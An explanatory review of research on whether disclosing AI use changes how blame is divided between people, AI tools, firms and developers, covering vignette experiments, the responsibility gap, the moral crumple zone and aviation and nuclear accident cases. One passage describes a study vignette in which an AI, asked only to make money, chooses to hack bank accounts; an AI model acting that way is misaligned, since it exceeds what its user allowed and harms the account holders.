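# Does disclosing AI involvement shift blame from the human to the machine?

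## What disclosure, blame and responsibility mean here

When someone uses artificial intelligence (AI) in their work and the work turns out wrong, other people have to decide whom to hold answerable. Psychologists, legal scholars and researchers in human–computer interaction study how they decide. The question has become common as the tools have spread. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of US adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026. Some organisations now ask people to disclose when they have used one. Researchers disagree about whether disclosure shields a person from blame or attracts more of it, partly because they compare different situations and use the same words for different things.

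### One wrong figure, four versions

An analyst at a consulting firm sends a client a market report. One figure in it is wrong, and the client loses money by relying on it. The versions of this example differ only in how the analyst worked and in what other people learn about that work.

| Version | Did the analyst use AI? | Do observers know? | Did the analyst say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | Nothing to know | No |
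| Hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes, from the analyst | Yes |
| Exposed | Yes | Yes, from a colleague | No |

An observer is anyone who judges the outcome from outside, such as the client, the analyst's manager or a juror. AI disclosure is a statement by the person or organisation responsible for some work that they used AI in it. Here it is a line at the foot of the report. Exposure is when people learn about the AI use from someone other than the user, after the user kept silent.

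The effect of using AI is the difference in blame between the no-AI version and the version where AI use is hidden. Observers believe the same thing about how the work was done in both, so they should blame the analyst equally if the error is the same. Using AI can affect blame here only by changing whether the work contains an error, how big the error is, or how strange it looks.

Comparing the hidden version with the exposed one shows the effect of observers knowing about the AI. The analyst does the same thing and keeps quiet in both, so only the observers' information differs. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the colleague's discovery reveals the analyst's silence as well as the AI's involvement.

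The effect of disclosure can be estimated by comparing the disclosed and exposed versions, since observers know about the AI in both. But the exposed analyst has also concealed the AI use, so the comparison includes any effect of concealment. A cleaner test would use a firm whose software labels every AI-assisted report, and vary only whether the analyst adds their own disclosure. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a set of thirteen experiments, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust even when the audience already knew about the AI, and that people exposed by a third party lost more.

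A later experiment by the same pair, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), made a different comparison. In it, 94 participants read a dismissal letter from the managing director of a warehouse company. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other. Participants who saw only the loading wheel presumably assumed that the director wrote the letter himself, so the gap combines the effect of learning that he used AI with the effect of learning it from him.

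### Blame, responsibility, liability and trust

Blame is a negative moral judgement of an agent for a bad outcome. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish it from anger, which people can feel at the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong, which is about the act rather than the person. They also separate privately judging someone blameworthy from publicly blaming them, which requires grounds. On their account, it is socially unacceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why."

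Responsibility is the degree to which observers credit an outcome, good or bad, to an agent. Malle and colleagues leave the word out of their theory as "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used it to mean causing something, foreseeing it, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and being to blame for it. Others, such as Stedtler and Leventi (2025) in *Who is responsible?*, choose not to separate moral responsibility from blame. But a person can be fully responsible for an action and hardly to blame for it, as the analyst would be if they knew the figure was provisional but sent it because the client needed some number within the hour to stop a larger loss.

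Many studies of AI errors measure responsibility, and their results can depend on how the question is worded. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, with 200 people each, on bail decisions in which either an AI or a human gave the advice or made the decision. The experiments covered eight senses of responsibility. Participants gave the AI and the human similar ratings for blame and for causing the outcome, but they assigned the human much more of the task and of the duty to oversee it. A study that asked only who was "responsible" might have found a difference or none, depending on which sense its participants had in mind.

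Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, and it does not require moral fault. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's negligence, and in some places a manufacturer owes it for a defective product however careful it was. So the consulting firm might have to pay the client even if nobody thinks its owners did anything wrong. Observers may blame the chatbot, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued or pay compensation. If the client shifts some blame from the analyst to the chatbot, a person or company still has to pay any compensation owed.

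Trust is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, a standard definition that Schilke and Reimann adopt. It concerns what someone will do, whereas blame concerns what they have already done. The client might accept that no one could have expected the chatbot to invent that figure and blame the analyst very little, yet still send the next job to another firm. Trust can also fall when there is nothing to blame anyone for, as with the dismissal letter, which contained no error. Here, a trust penalty is the fall in trust in a person after others learn that the person used AI, whether or not anything went wrong.

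Such penalties may depend on how ordinary AI use is. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the programmer's competence, which is closely related to trust. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a drop as large as the one an earlier study reported.

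### How observers arrive at blame

In Malle and colleagues' path model of blame, an observer notices an event that breaks a norm, here the wrong figure, and asks whether an agent caused it. If so, the observer asks whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer weighs the agent's reasons, and good reasons reduce blame. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Blame for an accident requires both. Learning that the analyst used AI could change the observer's answer at any of these steps.

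**Cause.** Without AI, the analyst is the obvious cause of a wrong figure. Disclosing that a chatbot was used adds another possible cause, which should lower blame for the analyst to the extent that observers think the chatbot produced the figure. This effect is limited because people also count omissions as causes. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, give the example of a dog that bites a child in a park, where people blame the owner for letting it run loose. Similarly, an analyst who pasted in a chatbot's number without looking at it is blamed for letting the error through, rather than for getting the sum wrong.

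**Intention.** Observers will rarely think the analyst wanted the figure to be wrong, but some errors look like fraud. If the figure cites a survey that does not exist, readers of the no-AI version may well suspect that the analyst made the survey up. Learning that a chatbot wrote the passage gives them an innocent explanation, so blame should fall. But it also reveals that the analyst chose to use a chatbot and, in the exposed version, chose not to say so. Observers who think either choice broke a rule will treat it as intentional and judge the analyst's reasons for it. Saving effort and taking undeserved credit are poor reasons. The analyst may not have known there was such a rule, though. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short cases of AI-assisted writing and found that readers thought disclosure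 more necessary than writers did.

**Duty.** Getting figures right is part of an analyst's job in all four versions. AI could increase that duty, since an analyst who knows that chatbots invent numbers may be obliged to guard against it. It could also reduce the duty, for instance if the firm required the tool and promised that someone else would check its output. Observers would then probably hold the firm responsible.

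**Capacity** means being able to foresee an outcome and to avert it. Perceived control is how far observers think an agent could do both. An old experiment that Malle and colleagues discuss illustrates how much foresight matters when something else intervenes. A prankster tries to hide another person's ring in a shampoo bottle, and the ring ends up down the drain. When the prankster dropped it there by accident, participants rated her blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. When somebody else used the shampoo and washed the ring away, her blame was 7.2 if she could have foreseen this and 5.6 if she could not.

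If observers treat a chatbot roughly as they would that other person, disclosing AI use should reduce the analyst's blame a lot when invented figures seem unforeseeable, and very little when everyone knows that chatbots produce them. The excuse would then probably become less effective as people get used to the technology. This is a guess by analogy, and observers may not see a chatbot as an agent at all.

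*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's foresight at 81 and blame at 87. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 42 for foresight and 50 for blame. The two stories also differ in the user's intentions and the AI's freedom to choose, so the drop in blame cannot be attributed to foresight alone.

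By itself, the path model predicts which beliefs about the AI should raise blame and which should lower it, but not whether blame will rise or fall overall. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this with 199 mock jurors, who answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, intention, duty and capacity in accidents involving generative AI, and then divided the fault. When jurors judged that two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the one with more yes answers on duty and capacity received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs. The steps seem to predict fairly well who gets more blame, but they are a poor guide to how much.

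In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) offers a rival account in which people react favourably or unfavourably to a harmful event straight away, and this reaction can lead them to read the evidence in a way that supports blame. An observer who dislikes AI-written work might decide that the analyst is at fault and only afterwards conclude that the error was easy to foresee. High ratings of foresight would go with high ratings of blame on either account, so researchers can't use that correlation alone to tell which is right.

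### What a vignette experiment can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from vignette experiments. The researcher writes versions of a short case that differ only in the detail under test, and randomly assigns each participant to read one. Participants then rate blame, trust or another outcome. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups' average ratings must come from the detail that varied.

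Real offices do not offer this kind of control. Analysts who disclose AI use may be more careful than those who stay silent, or may have used it more heavily, and a comparison of their reputations would mix all of that together. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) shows how far a researcher can strip a comparison down. The study used versions of research papers that were identical except for the statement about AI use, so any difference in ratings had to come from that statement. (The reviewers were themselves AI systems, so the results are no guide to human readers. They marked papers down for reporting that an AI agent had done the research, with no sign of a penalty where AI had only assisted.)

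Researchers cannot learn whether AI makes errors more or less common from an experiment that holds the error fixed. Hidden AI use is also difficult to study, because a text saying that the analyst used AI and told no one discloses the AI use to the participant. The only way to put participants in the position of the deceived client is to leave AI out of the text, which makes it identical to the no-AI version. Participants then make their own assumptions about what the text leaves out, and researchers seldom know what those assumptions were.

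Participants can also miss the detail being tested. The code-review experiment had no formal check for this, but a search of the optional written comments found mentions of AI in 28 of 238 comments on code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 comments on other code. This suggests that some participants noticed the label, but it doesn't show how many missed it. The format of the question also matters, for example whether participants must divide 100 per cent of the blame among the parties or can rate each party separately.

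Surveys also differ from workplaces because participants judge a stranger, lose nothing by being harsh, and cannot ask what happened. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results concern first encounters with people the participants barely know, and may not apply to established relationships. A manager who has worked with the analyst for ten years could react very differently, and would have to defend any blame in front of colleagues.

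Researchers have drawn three rival answers from this kind of evidence and from real cases. The first is that observers who learn of the AI blame the analyst less, because they see the AI as a cause that the analyst could not fully foresee or control. This risks a responsibility gap, in which no human seems fairly answerable for a harm. The second is that disclosure makes the analyst look lazy or careless, so observers blame the analyst more, even when the analyst had little control over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this predicament the moral crumple zone. The third is that observers may instead blame the firm, the client who relied on the figure, or the developer. Some participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) stressed the developer's role, explaining that an AI system only acts as people have programmed it to.

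## The case that the machine takes some of the blame

The client has a reason to blame the analyst less, because the chatbot is a second explanation for the wrong figure and makes the analyst's part look smaller. The analyst still chose the tool and failed to check its output, but trusting a bad source usually looks less serious than making up a number.

This would not work with just any tool. If the analyst had typed the wrong formula into a spreadsheet, nobody would think of the spreadsheet as a second party, because it calculated exactly what the analyst entered. Nobody told the chatbot to produce the wrong figure, so it can look as though something other than the analyst produced it. The view therefore holds only if observers see the AI as more than a tool and subtract its share of the blame from the human's instead of adding it on top. There is better evidence for the first condition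 than for the second.

### Why anyone would blame a machine

Mind perception is the degree to which people think an entity can plan, intend and feel. It matters because people normally blame things that could have known or chosen better. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) gives the example of a traffic jam, which can make someone late but cannot deserve blame for it. Most philosophers would put robots in the same category, but many other people would not. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms.

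Their explanation starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, the habit of predicting complicated things by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. It is much easier to think that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes than to work through its software. People who think this way may then start judging the machine morally for what it supposedly wanted or knew.

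Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a story in which Jarvis, who manages the fields on a potato farm, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and they blamed the robot only somewhat less than the human or the company. They blamed all three more when Jarvis knew about the pollution. They also seemed to mean literally that the robot knew, since they did not switch to saying that it only "knew", in inverted commas, when given that option.

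Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made the neighbours ill than when heavy rain diluted it and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants sensed that blaming a robot for real harm could let the responsible humans get away with it. That may be right, but participants were asked only about Jarvis, so their answers cannot show whether they blamed the farm's owners instead. If their explanation is right, the machine would be least useful as an excuse when someone has been hurt.

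### The responsibility gap

The worry that blaming a machine leaves nobody answerable predates chatbots. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the common understanding of candles gave the user no reason to expect that.

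Matthias argues that machines which learn break this arrangement. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. As more machines behave this way, more harms will occur over which no human had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society could avoid these harms only by giving up the machines, which Matthias does not think is realistic.

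His argument is about who deserves blame, whereas the experiments measure whom people actually blame, and the two can differ. Observers might blame a chatbot for a wrong figure that the analyst had every opportunity to check, leaving nobody to answer for the error even though somebody should.

The analyst's case also probably doesn't contain the kind of gap Matthias describes. His examples are ones where human supervision is impossible or would defeat the purpose, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, but the analyst could have looked the figure up. Stuart and Kneer note that some philosophers reply to Matthias that a user who knowingly takes a risk with an AI is responsible for the result. That would include an analyst who knows that chatbots invent figures. If nobody is held responsible for the client's loss, the most likely reason is that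 observers were too lenient.

### Blaming an AI for messages it did not write

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, looked for this kind of leniency in ordinary text messaging. They had 113 students at an American university each exchange messages with someone the student took for another participant. The partner actually worked for the researchers and followed a script.

After five minutes of small talk, the two had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people, of whom the top five would get places in a lifeboat. In some conversations the partner went along with the student's choices, with messages like "Sounds good". In others the partner kept objecting and made agreement impossible. Some students used WhatsApp, while the rest used Allo, a now-withdrawn Google app that suggested short replies the user could send with one tap.

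Afterwards the students divided 100 per cent of the responsibility for the outcome between themselves and their partner. Those on Allo could also assign some to the AI. The researchers dropped 15 conversations in which the partner's language was out of line with the others, which left 98. These were the average shares:

| Conversation | Partner | Student | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, WhatsApp | 48.2 | 51.8 | Not offered |
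| Successful, Allo | 47.5 | 48.3 | 4.3 |
| Failed, WhatsApp | 83.5 | 16.5 | Not offered |
| Failed, Allo | 64.0 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

The AI's shares here are 100 minus the other two shares. Hohenstein and Jung themselves report a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. That puts the AI's share of the blame for a failed conversation at only 7.5 per cent, compared with 15.8 here, because a few students put a lot of blame on the AI while many gave it little or none.

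The partner's share was about 19 points lower with Allo when the conversation failed, but hardly differed when it succeeded. The researchers conclude that the AI served as a moral crumple zone. This reverses Elish's use of the term, in which the human absorbs the blame.

The partner never used any of Allo's suggestions. Every objection came from the script, and students on WhatsApp received the same sort of messages. The difference therefore has to come from what the students believed or suspected, not from anything the AI did to the partner's side of the conversation. They had seen the suggestions on their own phones and could not tell whether the partner had typed a reply or tapped a suggestion. It was reasonable to suspect tapping, because Hohenstein and Jung had built the scripts out of phrases from an earlier study of suggested replies. This makes the experiment unusually informative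 about the effect of observers' beliefs, as distinct from AI use. It did not test disclosure, because the partner never mentioned AI.

There are other possible explanations. The AI was also on the students' side of the conversation, and students on Allo wrote about 18 per cent fewer words, so some may have held it responsible for what it did to their own messages. The apps also differ in ways other than the suggestions. And because the shares had to add up to 100, adding a third party could have lowered the partner's share automatically. The successful conversations are some evidence against this last explanation, since students had the same third option there and the AI's share was not reliably above zero. But people may look for others to blame only when something has gone wrong.

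The size of the effect is very uncertain because each of the two failed groups had only 24 students, and their answers varied a lot. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 3 to 36 points.

### AI assistants and ordinary tools

Separate ratings avoid the arithmetic problem, because a participant can hold both the human and the machine fully responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) used them in an online experiment with 746 people. Participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that passed on information by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was switched on or off, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated, on a slider from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver was responsible and, separately, that the AI was.

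After a crash, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the AI assistant had been on, and the AI's was 47 points higher. Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. This supports the view that the machine takes some of the blame more strongly than Hohenstein and Jung's result does, because participants could rate the AI higher without rating the driver lower. It also goes against a plausible prediction that Longin and colleagues had considered, that people would hold a better-informed driver *more* responsible.

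Yet participants firmly agreed, when asked, that the assistant was a tool. They also assigned no more responsibility to the talking assistant than to the vibrating one, though they presumably would have if they were responding to a humanlike voice. People seem able to hold an AI partly responsible for a crash without believing, at least on reflection, that it is anything more than equipment.

Longin and colleagues ran a second study, with 194 people, without the AI label to find out whether any device would have the same effect. Participants did not rate the ordinary device as more responsible when it was switched on. So the word "AI" does seem to lead people to consider a device responsible alongside the human, in a way that an ordinary warning system does not.

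The evidence is less clear on whether it lowers the driver's rating more than the ordinary device does. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on. Longin and colleagues treat this as no effect because it was not significant in their statistical model, but the margins of error around this fall and the earlier 28-point fall overlap considerably. Part of the fall in the driver's rating may come from having any kind of help.

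The assistant also got far more credit than blame, so people don't simply use the machine as a scapegoat. Its rating was 86 points higher when the car avoided the crash than when it crashed, whereas the driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. Hohenstein and Jung found instead that the AI mattered only when things went badly. The tasks may explain the difference. A warning system exists to prevent crashes, so people can plausibly credit it when one doesn't happen, while a few suggested replies contribute very little to a friendly agreement about a lifeboat.

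### A weaker signal about the sender

AI involvement could also protect someone without anybody blaming the AI. Observers normally take a rude message as evidence about its sender, but the evidence is weaker if an AI helped write it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two studies with a total of 399 participants, reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*.

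In the first study, 119 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend, John. The event goes badly, and John sends a message that either apologises or blames the participant. Half of the messages carried a label stating that AI had helped write parts of them. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to write such a message, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A message that gets 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 6/(6+2), or 0.75, which makes it good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence of either warmth or coldness.

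Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blaming message 0.39. With it, both scored 0.50, so on average the label removed what the messages had revealed about John. The drop for the apology was clear. The rise for the blaming message, which is the change that would help someone who had behaved badly, was small enough to be chance (p = 0.21).

The second study, with 280 people, had the same weakness. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after he thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. The label lowered his rating by 0.83 for thanks and 1.08 for an apology. His ratings for bragging and blaming were slightly higher with the label, by 0.23 and 0.14, but neither difference was significant, so the label had no detectable benefit for him there. It also made him look less competent, with an average rating across all the messages of 4.09 with the label and 4.70 without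 it.

Khadpe and colleagues think their account explains why Hohenstein and Jung's students judged an awkward partner less harshly. It fits the failed conversations well enough, but not the successful ones. There, a weaker signal should have made an agreeable partner seem less trustworthy, but students on Allo trusted the partner more.

On this account, a chatbot's involvement might make the invented survey weaker evidence that the analyst was dishonest. But the client is mainly judging competence, and in the studies the label harmed impressions of competence. The studies also measured impressions of character and ability rather than blame. Because the label didn't make clear whether John or his messaging app had added it, they can't separate the effect of John disclosing his AI use from the effect of participants knowing about it.

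### Punishment with real money

Rating someone costs the rater no money and has no effect on the person rated. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) instead let 149 participants at a German university change each other's pay. Each participant first tried to solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes, then chose whether to submit their own answers or those of a delegate. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The algorithm was set to err as often as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the ten submitted answers at random, and a third person received a bonus only if that answer was right.

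The third person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. They chose an amount in advance for each possible case, based on whether the decision-maker did the work or delegated it and whether it succeeded or failed. The average adjustment was positive even for failures, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

| Outcome and type of delegate | Own work | Delegated |
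|---|---|---|
| Failure, machine delegate | 8.53 | 12.96 |
| Failure, human delegate | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Success, machine delegate | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Success, human delegate | 20.28 | 20.94 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine got 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a significant difference (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a human got only 0.97 units more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

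The results don't quite support that. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Showing that requires comparing 4.43 with 0.97, and a rough calculation from the published averages and p-values suggests that a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p of about 0.2). Delegating to the machine also went with 3.22 extra units after a success. That was not significant either, but participants may have liked the choice of the algorithm regardless of the outcome. There is still some evidence that people punish a failure less when a machine caused it than when the decision-maker did, with about 44 cents at stake.

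Other evidence suggests that the leniency may not be due to the machine. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that people punished selfish decision-makers less if they had received selfish advice than if they had received no advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, even though people thought those who had followed the AI were more responsible. Advice differs from delegation, though, because someone who takes advice still makes the final decision.

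If machines shield people from blame, people might use them to escape punishment. Feier and colleagues found no clear sign of this. In their study, 56 per cent delegated when the delegate was a machine and 46 per cent when it was a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who expected to have made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate, as one would hope. People may be more tempted when they can gain by cheating. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people in a set of experiments were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine, and over 80 per cent cheated when they could just give it a goal. This doesn't show that they were trying to avoid blame, since they may only have found it easier to cheat without spelling out the dishonest step.

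### Whether blaming the machine excuses anyone

A sceptic can accept that people blame machines and still deny that this reduces the blame on the human, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. Two people who rob a shop together can each deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone, and the client could likewise be furious with both the chatbot and the analyst.

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the idea that the machine takes some of the blame. It reports two experiments with 911 people in total. Participants used an AI app to help them decide whether mushrooms in photographs were safe to eat. They then imagined that they had given a friend a mushroom the app had wrongly labelled safe, and that the friend fell ill. In the second experiment, they rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. On average, they gave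 themselves 4.74, the AI 4.63, the developers 4.27 and the friend 3.70.

How much participants blamed the app was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (the correlation was 0.01), which suggests that they were not blaming it to excuse themselves. In their written comments, a few described themselves as merely following the app's instructions, but most assigned at least some blame to most of those involved.

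People tended to blame themselves more when they thought they could have spotted the app's mistake, as Malle and colleagues' path model would predict, though the correlation was weak (0.17). They tended to blame the app more when they thought it was responsible for its own actions (0.30). Whether they thought it had a mind of its own made almost no direct difference. Few thought it did, with an average rating of 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Leichtmann and colleagues argue that mind perception still matters indirectly, since people who saw more of a mind in the app also thought it was more responsible. These are all correlations, so they can't show which belief came first.

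The researchers had also expected that an app that explained its classifications would be harder to use as an excuse, because users would be more likely to notice that something was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who saw explanations blamed the AI less than those who did not (3.72 versus 4.15). But they did not blame themselves significantly more, and the second experiment did not reproduce the reduction in blame for the AI.

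The mushroom study is good evidence that a high blame rating for a machine doesn't imply a low one for its user, but weaker evidence that machines never excuse anyone. Every participant had the app, so the study can't show how much they would have blamed themselves without it. People without the app could have blamed themselves a full point more, even if self-blame and blame of the app were unrelated among those who had it. The participants were also judging themselves, and an outside observer might be more or less forgiving.

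Longin and colleagues made the missing comparison, using separate ratings and outside observers, and found that the driver's rated responsibility fell. This is probably the best answer to the sceptic, even if some of the fall would have occurred with an ordinary device. The reduction was limited, though. After a crash with the assistant switched on, participants still rated the driver's responsibility 68 points above the AI's.

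## The case that the human is blamed more

The opposite view is that people who work with a machine get more of the blame, sometimes including blame that belongs to someone else. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote about nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars a few years before chatbots were common in offices.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing force in a crash. When the system fails, people misattribute responsibility to an operator who had limited control over it, usually whoever was nearest to the controls, and the technology's reputation is protected. This can happen without anyone intending it, through the way engineers design a system, regulators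 certify it and journalists report its failures.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium in the core melted.

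Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes news coverage for treating their mistakes as nearly the whole explanation. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

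The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane's computers stopped protecting it against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. To recover, the pilots needed to push the nose down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

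French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces this partly to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying and pilots lose manual skills as a result.

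### What would count against it

Whether Flight 447 is a good example depends on what counts as control. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. In a narrow sense they had full control, because the computers had stopped overriding them. Their control was limited only in the broader sense that they were unlikely to use it well, because they had little experience of manual flying, had spent long hours watching an autopilot, and faced confusing warnings. In Malle and colleagues' path model, this would be a question of capacity, and people can reasonably disagree about how much lost skill excuses someone.

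A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but in May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court, and Air France said it would appeal too. If the conviction stands, it will support Elish's view that early coverage put too much blame on the pilots. It will also show that blame can move back up to the companies, though here that took 17 years.

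About seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, the presidential commission that investigated it, known as the Kemeny Commission, agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but denied that this was the fundamental cause. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes deficient training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed. The commission attributed these failings to the plant's owner, its suppliers and the federal regulator. At the hearing recorded in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980),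 Senator Gary Hart called the report "a striking indictment of the institutions most involved".

Elish knows about these findings and argues that the story of operator error persisted despite them. Her evidence includes a 1999 television documentary in which a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. The documentary shows that the story was still being told, but not how many people believed it.

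She also offers a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would give another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish infers from the contrast that crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. They are also more likely when the operator could see that something was wrong, and when the machine did what its designers intended.

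These conditions make the idea easier to test. It would count against the idea if, in a broad sample of accidents, operators with little control generally escaped blame, even in the first weeks of coverage. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they are evidence that it happens but not of how often. They also lack a baseline, because we can't know whether reporters would have been kinder to the crew of Flight 447 if the aircraft had been less automated. Elish notes that "pilot error" has long been a catch-all explanation for air accidents. She takes this as support, but it could equally mean that people blame whoever was at the controls, whether or not the aircraft was automated.

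### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

Experiments can supply the missing baseline, at least for less serious failures. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications in a team with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found the team responsible for an error but did not establish which member had made it. Some participants imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else.

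They divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two team members. These are the employee's average shares out of 100:

| Study, error and employee | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discriminatory lending, participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: Falsified client information, someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers, someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
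| 3: Loans too large to repay, participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending, someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending, participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(Nyilasy and colleagues' overview of the studies puts the largest difference at 14.2, but their detailed results give 13.2.)

The employee got a larger share of the blame with an AI partner every time, and the seriousness of the error made little difference. Wrong file numbers, which only meant overtime for another team, produced nearly as large a gap as falsified client information. The effect also held when participants judged themselves, which is surprising because people tend to shift blame for a shared failure onto others.

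The third study found no support for one possible explanation, that working with an AI makes people feel replaceable and they take responsibility for mistakes to show their worth. Participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility.

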